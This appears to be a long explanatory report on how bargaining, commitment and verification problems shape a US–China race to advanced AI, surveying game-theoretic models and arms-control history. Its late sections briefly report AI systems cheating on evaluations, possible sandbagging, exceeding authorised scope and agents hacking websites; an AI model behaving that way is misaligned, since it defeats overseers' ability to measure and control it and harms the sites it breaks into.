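It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough to deter a state. Patell and Guest, who consider an American advantage, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Money is also a weak guarantee, because a sum that is large today may be trivial to a country that advanced AI has made much richer.

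The United States could soon take several measures to reassure a rival. Diplomacy can show which goals American officials keep returning to, but a government loses nothing by making private promises it does not intend to keep. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. However, training does not make systems follow such documents reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. Congress could demand more say over the use of force, which would make it harder for a president to exploit an AI advantage alone. The wording of such a law would matter, since one earlier bill defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which might not cover a quick attack carried out by AI.

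More speculative measures would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would be a reducible cost with no set date for the chips' return. However, the stake must be large enough to matter, and a dominant United States might retake the chips by force. A second proposal is a device that would shut down important American systems if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A false alarm from the device would be harmful, and a rival would have reason to cause one.

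The United States could reassure a rival most completely by making itself unable to exploit the advantage, for example by building only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities. The rival would have to verify that the United States had no secret systems, and that the permitted ones could not help build dangerous successors or invent new weapons. Patell and Guest think that the technology for verifying this is far from ready, and that such strict limits might block useful research.

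They conclude that no single measure the United States could take soon would be enough to reassure a rival, though several together might be. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it, reassurance would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. It is easier if the rival has doubts. In the example, suppose the follower thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leader would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would then abuse it. The follower therefore sees a 12.5 per cent chance of abuse, which is too low for it to attack. A promise may also need to last only until the follower catches up.

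This conclusion is reasonable for uncertain rivals, but the model provides little information about how large a penalty any of the measures would create. It also leaves out bargaining. A leader could reassure a follower by giving it a share of the benefits as well, which would leave the follower with less to gain from attacking.

### Reassurance that alarms

A disclosure meant to reassure a rival about intentions can also change its estimate of capability. Patell and Guest give the example of the US Department of Defense promising to use AI-derived weapons from its secret programmes only in response to aggression. The promise would suggest restraint, but also that such weapons were coming. They think the benefit probably outweighs the risk, because the promise would be weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

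A leader's promise not to abuse a decisive advantage can provoke an attack or prevent one, depending on what the follower already believed. Suppose the follower attacks once it puts the danger at 20 per cent. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would abuse one, so the danger is 15 per cent and it does not attack. The promise then lowers the second estimate to 40 per cent but raises the first to 60. The danger rises to 24 per cent and the follower attacks. If the follower had already put the leader's chance of an advantage at 45 per cent and the promise had not changed that, the danger would have dropped from 22.5 to 18 per cent, and the promise would have prevented an attack.

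A leader whose progress is already well known therefore has less to lose by making such promises. A leader whose progress is secret would do better to make them as general policy, long before it has anything to hide, because rivals are more likely to treat a sudden promise from a secretive state as evidence about its weapons.

Uncertainty about a leader's intentions also complicates proof of its capability. In the race models, a state's enmity depends partly on what it expects the winner to do. Learning that the leader is close to winning may give a follower a reason to attack if it expects conquest, but matters less if it expects decent treatment.

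### Whether commitment or information is the main obstacle

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts more weight on commitment than on private information, and the case for doing so is strong if a decisive advantage is possible. Inspectors can tell the follower how far the leader has got, but they can't make the leader keep its promise after it has won. If the follower's chance of winning falls from 0.45 to almost zero, the shift is more than four times the joint race cost of 0.10. Powell also argues that private information explains long wars poorly. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war, each side usually understands the other's strength and resolve, yet the fighting continues.

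This last argument is weaker for AI. Fearon allowed that hidden information may explain the early phases of some civil wars, and two states deciding whether to race or attack are at a similarly early stage. Powell himself says that studying commitment separately does not make information unimportant.

The size of the commitment problem also depends on what states believe. If the follower thinks the leader has less than a 22 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that its own chance of winning will otherwise stay the same, the best deal the leader could keep to can still be better for the follower than racing. Evidence that a decisive advantage is impossible could therefore remove the problem without anyone enforcing a promise. But the leader may share much of the follower's uncertainty, so it may not have this evidence either.

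The early Cold War gives some reason to doubt that a foreseen shift in power makes war likely. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring a nuclear-armed Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". Powell uses the letter to show that states may fight if staying armed costs more than a war would. The United States did not attack, although it expected Soviet nuclear forces to grow. Either Eisenhower thought a war would cost more than deterrence, or he had other reasons not to attack.

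Information and commitment are also hard to separate in practice, because enforcing a promise requires information. The country holding American chips would have to know that the United States had broken its word before seizing them. It would also have to know how many chips the United States had kept elsewhere, because losing the seized ones would hurt much less if enough remained to carry on.

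## Information arrangements under which a sharing deal can hold

A sharing deal can hold if both states know roughly how far apart they are in AI capability and the follower could still go back to racing, even if neither sees everything the other does. This comes from *The IAEA Solution*, in which Stafford and Trager model a bargain like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees. The agency helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to build weapons.

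### Sharing some discoveries to stop a race

In the model, two states race towards transformative AI by making one discovery after another. In each period a state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research produces a discovery with probability $\nu$, and each discovery at the frontier brings transformative AI with probability $\theta$. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery is worth $\alpha$ per period to the leader if only the leader has made it, and $\alpha/2$ per period to each state if both have. The first state to reach transformative AI gains $\tau$ in every later period, and the other loses $\kappa$.

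The gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader is ahead. Under the pact, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the last discovery, which brings transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both race from then on.

The follower saves the cost of research and still gets a growing stock of technology. It also causes no accidents, because the leader has already tested everything it shares. In return, the follower gives up any chance of reaching transformative AI first.

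In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, $\nu = 0.4$, $\theta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\tau = 1$ and $\kappa = 4$. Accidents cost each state 0.25 on average for every period in which one of them does research, and the states value each period 5 per cent less than the one before. A leader working alone would take 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. The pact holds only if the gap is exactly 2:

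- If the gap is 1, the follower has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race.
- If the gap is 3 or more, the leader stops sharing.

The leader gains 0.45 in every later period by withholding one discovery. The follower then returns to research, and the leader loses 0.25 per period from the follower's accidents. The leader has little else to lose unless the follower might overtake it, because the follower would make discoveries about as fast as the leader would have shared them. Overtaking is unlikely when the gap is wide, so the leader keeps its discoveries to itself.

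Under these payoffs, a leader would share with a follower that had no hope of catching up if each discovery were worth less than 0.5, because the accidents would then harm the leader more than withholding would benefit it. If each discovery were worth less than about 0.33, a very distant follower would give up research even without a pact.

High stakes help sustain the pact in this example. If losing the race reduces the follower's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never keep it because it no longer fears a race enough to give anything away to prevent one.

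### Why the states have to know the gap

If the true gap is 2 but the follower thinks it is 1, the follower refuses a pact that would have suited both states. If the gap is 3 and the follower thinks it is 2, the follower signs and the leader breaks the pact when it makes its next discovery. The follower also has to know how many discoveries the leader has made, since it is supposed to receive one for each.

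Stafford and Trager test how much monitoring the pact needs by hiding each state's conduct in turn. When the follower can do research in secret, it can't use the results openly, and an accident would expose the research. The pact still holds in some cases, for example when transformative AI is many discoveries away, because the follower would be spending resources to develop technology that it will receive anyway if it waits. They also suggest that a little cheating by the follower could help, because it would make followers more willing to sign and leaders might not mind it much.

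When the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule instead. The follower then doesn't need to count discoveries, but the gap between the two states varies at random. Suppose the leader makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods and shares one every three periods. By the first transfer, a gap of 2 has a 43 per cent chance of staying at 2, a 22 per cent chance of shrinking to 1 and a 35 per cent chance of growing to 3 or more. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell whether the leader has made too few discoveries or is cheating. The pact can survive this for some parameter values, but it always has some chance of collapsing.

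In both versions, what the states do after they sign is hidden, but the starting gap seems to remain common knowledge. The versions therefore support the claim that a deal can survive poor monitoring, but not that it can survive when the states don't know who is ahead and by how much.

### Why technology can work where money fails

A deal in which the leader pays the follower to stay out fails because of the commitment problem described earlier. The gap grows while the follower does no research, and once it is wide enough, the leader can safely stop paying. The follower would start racing before then. The leader foresees this, and by the same reasoning at each earlier step, the deal fails from the start.

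A technology-sharing pact keeps the gap between leader and follower constant, so the follower's threat to resume racing is as strong in the twentieth period as in the first. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can hold where payment fails if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases only payment works. Remote access to the leader's AI systems would probably work more like a payment, since the follower would not learn how to build them.

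In the model, the follower cannot attack. Sharing would do little to reassure a follower that expects conquest, because the leader still gets transformative AI first.

Stafford and Trager illustrate the model with the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the countries that objected could build a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. This fits the model, since the leaders made concessions when some followers were close enough to a bomb to worry them.

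It is less clear that the technology persuaded countries to give up weapons. Stafford and Trager note that the historian Dane Swango rejects the view that the treaty was a technology-for-restraint bargain. Some studies also find that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies finds that joining the treaty made countries less likely to seek them.

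The treaty also preserves a version of the follower's threat, because Article X allows members to withdraw. In 2025 Iran threatened to withdraw if Britain, France and Germany restored United Nations sanctions, and they restored them anyway. A threat to withdraw protects a follower only if the other side fears what the follower would do afterward.

### Proof of strength before the offer

To sign a deal, the leader must offer terms that the follower will accept. In the earlier example of an unverified offer, the leader thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the follower was strong, with a 0.45 chance of winning a race rather than a weak follower's 0.15. It offered 0.10, which only a weak follower would accept, so the states raced 40 per cent of the time and the leader got 0.74 on average.

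If the leader can verify the follower's strength before making the offer, it offers 0.40 to a strong follower and 0.10 to a weak one. Both accept, so no race occurs, and the leader's average payoff is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.78.

The gain of 0.04 is the average waste from the races that no longer happen, and the leader gets all of it. A strong follower still ends up with 0.40 and a weak one with 0.10. A follower therefore has no reason to prove anything, and if proof would reveal a valuable method, a strong follower has a reason to refuse. The leader can fix this by offering more in return for proof. If it adds 0.02 to each offer, it still gets 0.76, and both types of follower do better than they would without disclosure.

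Disclosure has a different effect if the leader already thinks the follower is probably strong. If it puts the probability at 80 per cent, it would offer 0.40 whether the follower is weak or strong, and there would be no race. Verification would raise the leader's average payoff from 0.60 to 0.66, but only by taking 0.30 from a weak follower, which would resist it. No side payment can make both states better off, because there is no race to prevent.

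A weak follower may be unable to keep its capabilities private for long, because the leader will take a refusal to disclose them as a sign of weakness unless strong followers also have reasons not to disclose.

The Soviet response to President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955 looks like resistance of this sort. Eisenhower suggested that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The Soviet Union was weaker than many Americans believed, so it stood to lose from an accurate count. But it also had good military reasons to hide its bases, so the refusal alone does not show which motive mattered more.

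Who sees the proof also matters. A state can show its rival a system in private, while a public test also informs other governments and their companies. A public test makes it harder for the rival to pretend later that it never saw the proof, but it may also draw new competitors into the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that public information can be dangerous in a decisive race, and the same danger applies to private disclosure between two rivals, because if the talks then fail, both states race with full knowledge of how close they are. A state that discloses before securing any terms therefore runs a risk that the offer example leaves out.

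### What talks can achieve without proof

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay asked under what conditions some procedure could guarantee peace between two states when either can refuse any settlement. They covered every possible negotiation with the revelation principle, a theorem by the economist Roger Myerson. It shows that any outcome of a negotiation can also be reached through a simpler procedure in which each state reports its type and does best by reporting honestly. If none of these simpler procedures can rule out war, no negotiation can.

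As explained earlier, hidden costs of fighting need not prevent a guaranteed peace, but hidden strength can. Let $P_F$ be the chance of winning that the strongest type of follower expects, and $P_L$ the chance of losing that the strongest type of leader expects. No procedure can guarantee peace when

$$c_F + c_L < P_F - P_L.$$

In the offer example, $P_F$ is 0.45. The leader has only one type, and it expects to lose with probability 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.27. The threshold is therefore 0.18, well above the joint cost of 0.10. A strong follower needs at least 0.40, but the leader expects 0.68 from racing and will give up no more than 0.32.

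An outsider could make up the difference by contributing 0.08. Fey and Ramsay show that subsidies from a third country or an international organisation can secure peace in such cases. Other countries would have good reason to pay if an AI race could cause a disaster that affected them too.

The result applies to procedures in which a strong and a weak state can make the same claims. It does not apply to verified disclosure, because a weak programme cannot produce a strong programme's proof. Without proof, talks can make a race less likely but cannot rule it out.

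### A mediator who hears both sides

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states, each of which may be strong or weak. A mediator asks each state in private which it is, then recommends a split or gives up. Either state can refuse the recommendation and fight. The mediator has no money, no army and no information except what the states report.

Suppose fighting destroys 30 per cent of the prize, which a race with a 30 per cent chance of total disaster would also do on average. Each state is strong with probability 0.4. Equals win half the time, and a strong state beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time. Fighting a weak rival is then worth 0.63 to a strong state, and fighting a strong one is worth 0.35. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of peace:

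- 60 per cent if the states do not communicate before they settle or fight
- 88 per cent if they tell each other their types directly
- 93 per cent if they tell a confidential mediator.

In direct talks, a weak state that admits its weakness must accept a share of 0.37 from a strong rival. This tempts it to claim to be strong, and only the risk of meeting another state that makes the same claim deters it. Two such states have to fight 76 per cent of the time to make the lie unattractive.

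The mediator needs less of this deterrence because it sometimes protects a weak state. When one state is strong and the other weak, it recommends the 0.63–0.37 split 55 per cent of the time and an equal split otherwise. When both are strong, it recommends an equal split 58 per cent of the time and otherwise lets them fight. A strong state offered an equal split therefore doesn't know whether its rival is weak. It puts the chance that its rival is weak at 54 per cent, which makes fighting worth exactly 0.50, so it accepts. Since a weak state loses less by being honest, less fighting is needed to deter it from lying, and two strong states now fight only 42 per cent of the time.

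An arbitrator who could force the states to obey would do no better than this mediator. But the mediator must be willing to walk away from two strong states, knowing that they will then fight. Hörner and colleagues find that mediation may lose its advantage over direct talks if the mediator always seeks a settlement. This is a serious problem for AI, because a mediator who thinks a race could kill everyone will find it very hard to walk away, and both states will know this.

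Mediation is common enough to make the arrangement practical. Hörner and colleagues cite a count that found mediators in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 per cent of those after 1990. The count doesn't show how often the mediators were useful because of confidentiality.

A leader may also have no interest in a mediator. In the offer example, a mediator could lower the chance of a race from 40 to 24 per cent by getting strong followers to settle 40 per cent of the time. To keep weak followers from claiming to be strong, it would have to give them 0.22 on average instead of 0.10, which would cut the leader's average payoff from 0.74 to about 0.68. A leader that can dictate terms would therefore rather make its own offer and risk a race. Leventoğlu (2012), in *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation*, studies negotiations in which one side sets the rules, and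 finds that the chance of war depends on what kind of information the other side is hiding. Such a leader would do better with verification than with mediation, because verification can raise its payoff to 0.78.

### Binding the leader before it learns

A strong follower is sometimes worse off if it proves its strength before the leader has accepted terms. In the earlier example of a secret training method, racing in secret was worth 0.50 to a strong follower, but once the leader knew the secret, the leader could offer 0.40 and the follower would have to accept.

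Both states can do better if the leader first commits to a schedule of offers, such as 0.52 for a follower that proves it is strong and 0.12 for any other. If the follower has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, the leader expects 0.72 from this schedule. It would expect only 0.70 from a single low offer of 0.10, because it would sometimes race against a strong follower whose method it did not know. Each type of follower also gains 0.02.

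Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied agreements of this kind in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their players can commit to reveal private information if the others commit to suitable behaviour in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such players can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. The players they had in mind were computer programs that can inspect each other's code and so check that a commitment is real.

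Governments have nothing that reliable. In the example, the leader could gain 0.12 by learning the secret and then cutting its offer from 0.52 to 0.40, so the penalty for doing so would need to exceed that gain. The leader could deposit money or chips with a third country before the follower discloses anything, and lose them if it cut the offer. This is easier than enforcing a promise not to abuse a decisive advantage, because the gain from cheating is smaller and the third country needs to hold the deposit only until the follower receives its share.

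Committing to a schedule can also help when two states honestly disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two people who buy a robot to divide a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If they agree that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

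The same idea could make a deal between states possible. Suppose the follower is 90 per cent sure that tests will show it is strong, and the leader is 90 per cent sure that they will show the follower is weak. The follower then expects 0.37 from racing and the leader 0.77, so no fixed split satisfies both. If they agree that the follower gets 0.42 after a strong result and 0.12 after a weak one, the follower expects 0.39 and the leader 0.85, which is more than either expects from racing.

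Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, and that a single agent carries out the agreement. Two governments would need a test that both accepted in advance as fair. They would also need assurance that the side that lost the bet would honor it.

### When inspection gives too much away

Any arrangement that relies on proof reveals some information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, and what they see may help its rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman trace this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

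Powell's condition for shifts in power gives a rough estimate of how much a follower can reveal before a deal fails. If the joint race cost is 0.10, a follower with a 0.45 chance of winning can accept inspections only if what the leader learns lowers that chance by 0.10 or less. If the leader learns only where the follower's chips are, the follower's chance might fall to 0.38, so a deal is possible. If the leader also learns how to disable the chips or copy a training method, the chance might fall to 0.30, and the follower would do better to refuse.

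A deal is possible only if the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating shifts the odds by less than the two sides' combined losses from a race. A more dangerous race loosens this limit, because both sides have more to lose by exploiting what they learn. Inspections that reveal less also help, but they must be accurate enough for the other side to believe them.

Iraq's fear of exploitation was reasonable. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi military and security sites. The following month, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq's complaints about spying were partly true, but they were also convenient because Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors.

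Sharing safety technology raises the same difficulty in a milder form. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) describes how the United States shared basic methods for securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Ding argues that more complex methods are harder to share, because scientists must work closely together before they trust each other to pass on practical know-how without giving away secrets. A state that leads in AI might therefore find it easy to hand over a list of safety tests but much harder to teach a rival how to make its own systems safe.

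### What states build before they negotiate

An arrangement that settles disputes well may also encourage states to arm before talks begin. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2016) models states that each decide in secret whether to pay to become strong. Direct talks make each dispute less likely to end in war, but they also make a strong state's rival readier to concede, which raises the benefit of being strong and lowers its cost. More states then arm, and the overall chance of war can rise. Confidential mediation avoids this because the mediator must already keep the reward for claiming strength low to deter lies.

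In the mediation example, if the rival has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, a state gains 0.047 by being strong instead of weak when it expects a mediator, and 0.085 when it expects direct talks. If becoming strong costs 0.06, a weak state would therefore arm before direct talks but not before mediation.

Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would encourage or discourage arming. In the same example, verified disclosure would guarantee a settlement, but it would also raise the reward for being strong to at least 0.13, because a strong state facing a weak one would always get at least 0.63. Two governments that expected to divide the benefits of AI according to their verified capabilities might therefore speed up their programmes in the months before the talks.

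Similarly, in the earlier example of secret spending, if the leader could see the follower pay 0.10 to become strong, the follower would always pay it, instead of 75 per cent of the time, and there would be no race. But the follower would end up with 0.30 and the leader with 0.60, no more than they got on average when the spending was secret, because the extra spending on preparing for a race would use up what the states saved by avoiding a 25 per cent chance of one.

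The two states could save the money by agreeing that the follower will stay weak and receive 0.35, leaving the leader 0.65. The leader would be tempted to cut that share afterwards. But if the follower could still become strong for 0.10, it would respond to a cut by doing so and again end up with 0.30. A follower that can still resume can therefore make the leader give it at least 0.30. Stafford and Trager's pact gives the follower the same protection, which it loses if the gap grows too wide to close.

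There is a case for linking disclosure to limits on development, because a deal that only measures capability and then divides the benefits rewards the state that built the most. If inspectors can see capability, they can probably also see at least some of its growth, and a deal can freeze that growth from the day talks begin.

The table sets the arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | When the deal holds | What breaks it |
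|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without proof | Nothing reliable about strength | The joint cost of a race is high enough for one offer to suit every type | A weak state that poses as strong |
| Public disclosure | Capability, to everyone | Both sides gain by avoiding a race, and the leader pays for the proof | Weak states refuse; new rivals join; if talks fail, close rivals race knowing they are close |
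| Disclosure to the rival alone | Capability, to the other party | As above, with less risk of drawing in others | The rival uses the secret before agreeing to terms |
| Confidential mediator | Each state's own claim, and only hints to its rival | More often than after direct talks, but never with certainty in the cases where strength matters most | A leader that prefers to dictate terms; a mediator who will not walk away |
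| Disclosure conditional on commitment | Capability, after the other side has accepted terms | Even if a strong state's advantage depends on secrecy | Nobody can enforce the commitment |
| Inspection after signing | Conduct, and usually some capability | What the inspectors expose shifts the odds by less than the joint cost of a race | Inspection reveals targets or methods |
| Technology sharing on a schedule | The discoveries that the leader shares | The gap is within the range that suits both, and the follower can resume racing | The gap drifts, or one side misjudges it |

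## What states could learn about each other's AI by late 2026

A technology-sharing pact and a mutual slowdown both depend on what rivals can learn about each other's AI. By late 2026 the United States and China could each test the models that the other's companies had released, but they knew much less about the models those companies had not released.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The hidden lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model represents the gap between companies' internal and released models, and they cite a 2026 report on this gap by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI provided two examples that autumn. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,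 with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

A released model can also be weaker than the best one its developer has. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Some Chinese companies also deliberately limit how well their models can hack, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A foreign tester who finds that such a model can't break into a network learns little about whether the company has a model that can.

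Tests of released models show only the minimum a rival can do. Suppose tests put the follower's best released model 4 to 7 months behind the leader's, and each state's best internal model may be up to six months ahead of its best released one. The follower could then be as much as 13 months behind, if only the leader is holding back a better model, or two months ahead, if only the follower is.

Each state knows its own internal lead, so it can narrow this range. A leader with an internal lead of three months will put the follower between 1 and 10 months behind. In the earlier example of a fairly predictable race, with decisiveness of 6, if both sides are equally careful, a follower one month behind wins 38 per cent of the time and a follower ten months behind wins less than 1 per cent of the time.

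Those two followers differ more in their chances of winning than the strong and weak types in the bargaining examples, which won 45 and 15 per cent of the time. If a race lowers each state's payoff by 0.05, a leader that thinks it faces one of these two followers will make the low offer unless it is more than about 77 per cent sure that the follower is close behind. Testing released models is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of breakdown.

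### How accurately outsiders can measure

The range of 4 to 7 months in the example comes from an estimate that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in July 2026. It covers only the performance of leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on cyber tasks. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models from all countries were about 4 months behind the frontier. Tran cites a longer lag of 5 to 12 months on benchmarks.

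The estimates also depend on a small number of tests. According to a comment on the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models*, the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was Kimi K2 in November 2025. It performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The comment is a weak source, but if it is right, the best-known measure of how long AI systems can work on their own provided little information about Chinese progress in 2026.

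Open-weight models are easier to test thoroughly, because a tester can remove their safeguards and run them as many times as it likes. A follower that publishes its weights therefore shows more of what its released models can do than a leader that only sells access. But the leader learns nothing from published weights about what the follower has kept back.

Some measurements are uncertain even when the tester has good access. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs, the model cheated by finding a way to pass the test without doing the task. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

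The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. If time horizons double every four months, roughly the pace of recent models, that difference equals about 18 months of progress, much longer than any estimated gap between the two countries. Comparing two models with the same scoring rule would remove some of this uncertainty, unless one cheats more often than the other.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much a tester depends on the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A rival government would probably not see the model's reasoning, and would have less cause to believe the developer's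 answers.

### Claims and silence as signals

States that can't measure a rival's internal models may look at what its companies and leaders say about them. But a company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors, customers and researchers, or play it down to avoid regulation or keep competitors from reacting. These claims are hard to interpret because a foreign government cannot easily tell which motive is stronger.

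Politicians' claims are no more informative. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying "we are leading China, and all others". A president would say this whether the lead was two months or two years, so Chinese officials should learn almost nothing from it.

Claims that hurt the speaker are easier to believe. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The company had little to gain by inventing this, so the admission is fairly good evidence of what the agents could do and how poorly OpenAI controlled them.

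Chinese companies have disclosed less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Khaleej Times, thinks Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". If so, the small number of known incidents at Chinese labs is weak evidence that their systems are safer or less capable. Chan thinks Chinese models trail the American frontier but some are capable enough to cause real trouble.

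Outsiders sometimes discover incidents without the developer's help, but they may still not learn whose model was responsible. In October 2026 a team of cyber investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. If that is true, the agents' behaviour reveals little about Tencent's own capability. An intelligence service that saw the same activity would have to decide whether to believe the company.

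OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts come closest to a credible signal. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a rival can confirm that those results are correct without access to the model. But outsiders cannot see how much computing power the work took, how many attempts failed, or whether the model is equally good at tasks that matter for military or economic power.

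### Secrecy and theft in simulation games

Because nobody can observe how governments would behave in a real race to transformative AI, some researchers have simulated one with human players. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe the results in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The basic version has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as a treaty offer or a cyber-attack. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and a facilitator then decides the outcome.

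Teams may keep their research or other actions secret, in which case the facilitator settles the results in private. Both capabilities and conduct can therefore be hidden, and players don't start with reliable knowledge of either.

Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events across the games, which partly supports the view that hidden progress leaks. But theft also creates a new kind of hidden information, because a leader that doesn't know its model has been stolen will overestimate its lead, perhaps by many months, and may offer too little or refuse to negotiate.

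Teams that agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Companies often emphasised safety to governments but gave it low priority internally, so a government could misjudge its own side's programme as well as its rival's. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which made the facilitators worry more about war.

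These findings are suggestive, but the evidence behind them is weak:

- The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then reported what they remembered. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and "common" is their judgement, not a count.
- The players were mostly students, researchers and people working on AI. At least 39 games included someone with expert knowledge, but the listed groups do not include a government. None of the in-person games took place in China, so most of the people playing Chinese leaders were probably not Chinese.
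- The rules make espionage easy to choose, because each team has a stock of "cyber power" to spend. A real government would also have to consider its chance of being caught.

The games suggest that intelligent people can talk themselves into secrecy, theft and war under these conditions, but they are weaker evidence that governments would do so. They also do not test the information models, because the facilitators did not vary what the teams knew and compare the results.

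### Showing capability without giving it away

Some deals require a state to prove that it has a capability, as when a strong follower wants a larger share, while others require proof that it has no stronger capability than it has shown, as when a leader must show that it is not close to a breakthrough. In a 2025 report on verification, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that states could eventually verify many kinds of AI agreement, but that much of the technology still needed development. Three methods that have attracted particular interest differ in which kind of proof they provide.

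Confidential testing can show that a model has a certain ability without revealing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The two states first agree on a test. The developer loads an encrypted copy of its model onto a sealed computer, and the tester adds encrypted questions. The computer runs the test and releases only the score and a digital record of the program that produced it.

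Chip makers already sell processors that can keep data encrypted while processing it. To use them for confidential tests of AI models, two hostile governments would have to trust the hardware, which is difficult if one suspects that the other's companies built a back door into it. A developer could also submit a weaker model than its best, so a confidential test, like a test of a public model, would only set a lower bound on what the developer's best model can do.

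Monitoring a rival's computing power can help set an upper limit on how capable its AI could be. Training a leading model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count a site's chips and record how heavily it uses them without seeing any code or weights. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, but counting the chips inside requires access or devices that report on their use, and states have not agreed to allow either. The limit is also imprecise, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

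American chip policy affects how well the United States can estimate China's computing power. The government has some record of the chips American companies export to China, but not of those Chinese companies make. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He conceded that China would then make its own. A ban on sales might slow China, but it would also make Chinese computing power harder to estimate.

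Trump also promised to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. This would rule out the earlier proposal to reassure rivals by keeping American chips in a third country.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. These embedded evaluators could provide the most information because they can see a developer's internal models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed them as a first step towards slowing AI development, and Anthropic committed to having them regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

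In the more dangerous version of the worked example, the critical detection lag is about three and a half months, so an evaluator who reported every month would keep detection well within it. But an evaluator chosen by an American company does little to reassure the Chinese government, which may not see the reports or believe them. Admitting Chinese evaluators would solve this problem but create the security risk that makes arms control so rare.

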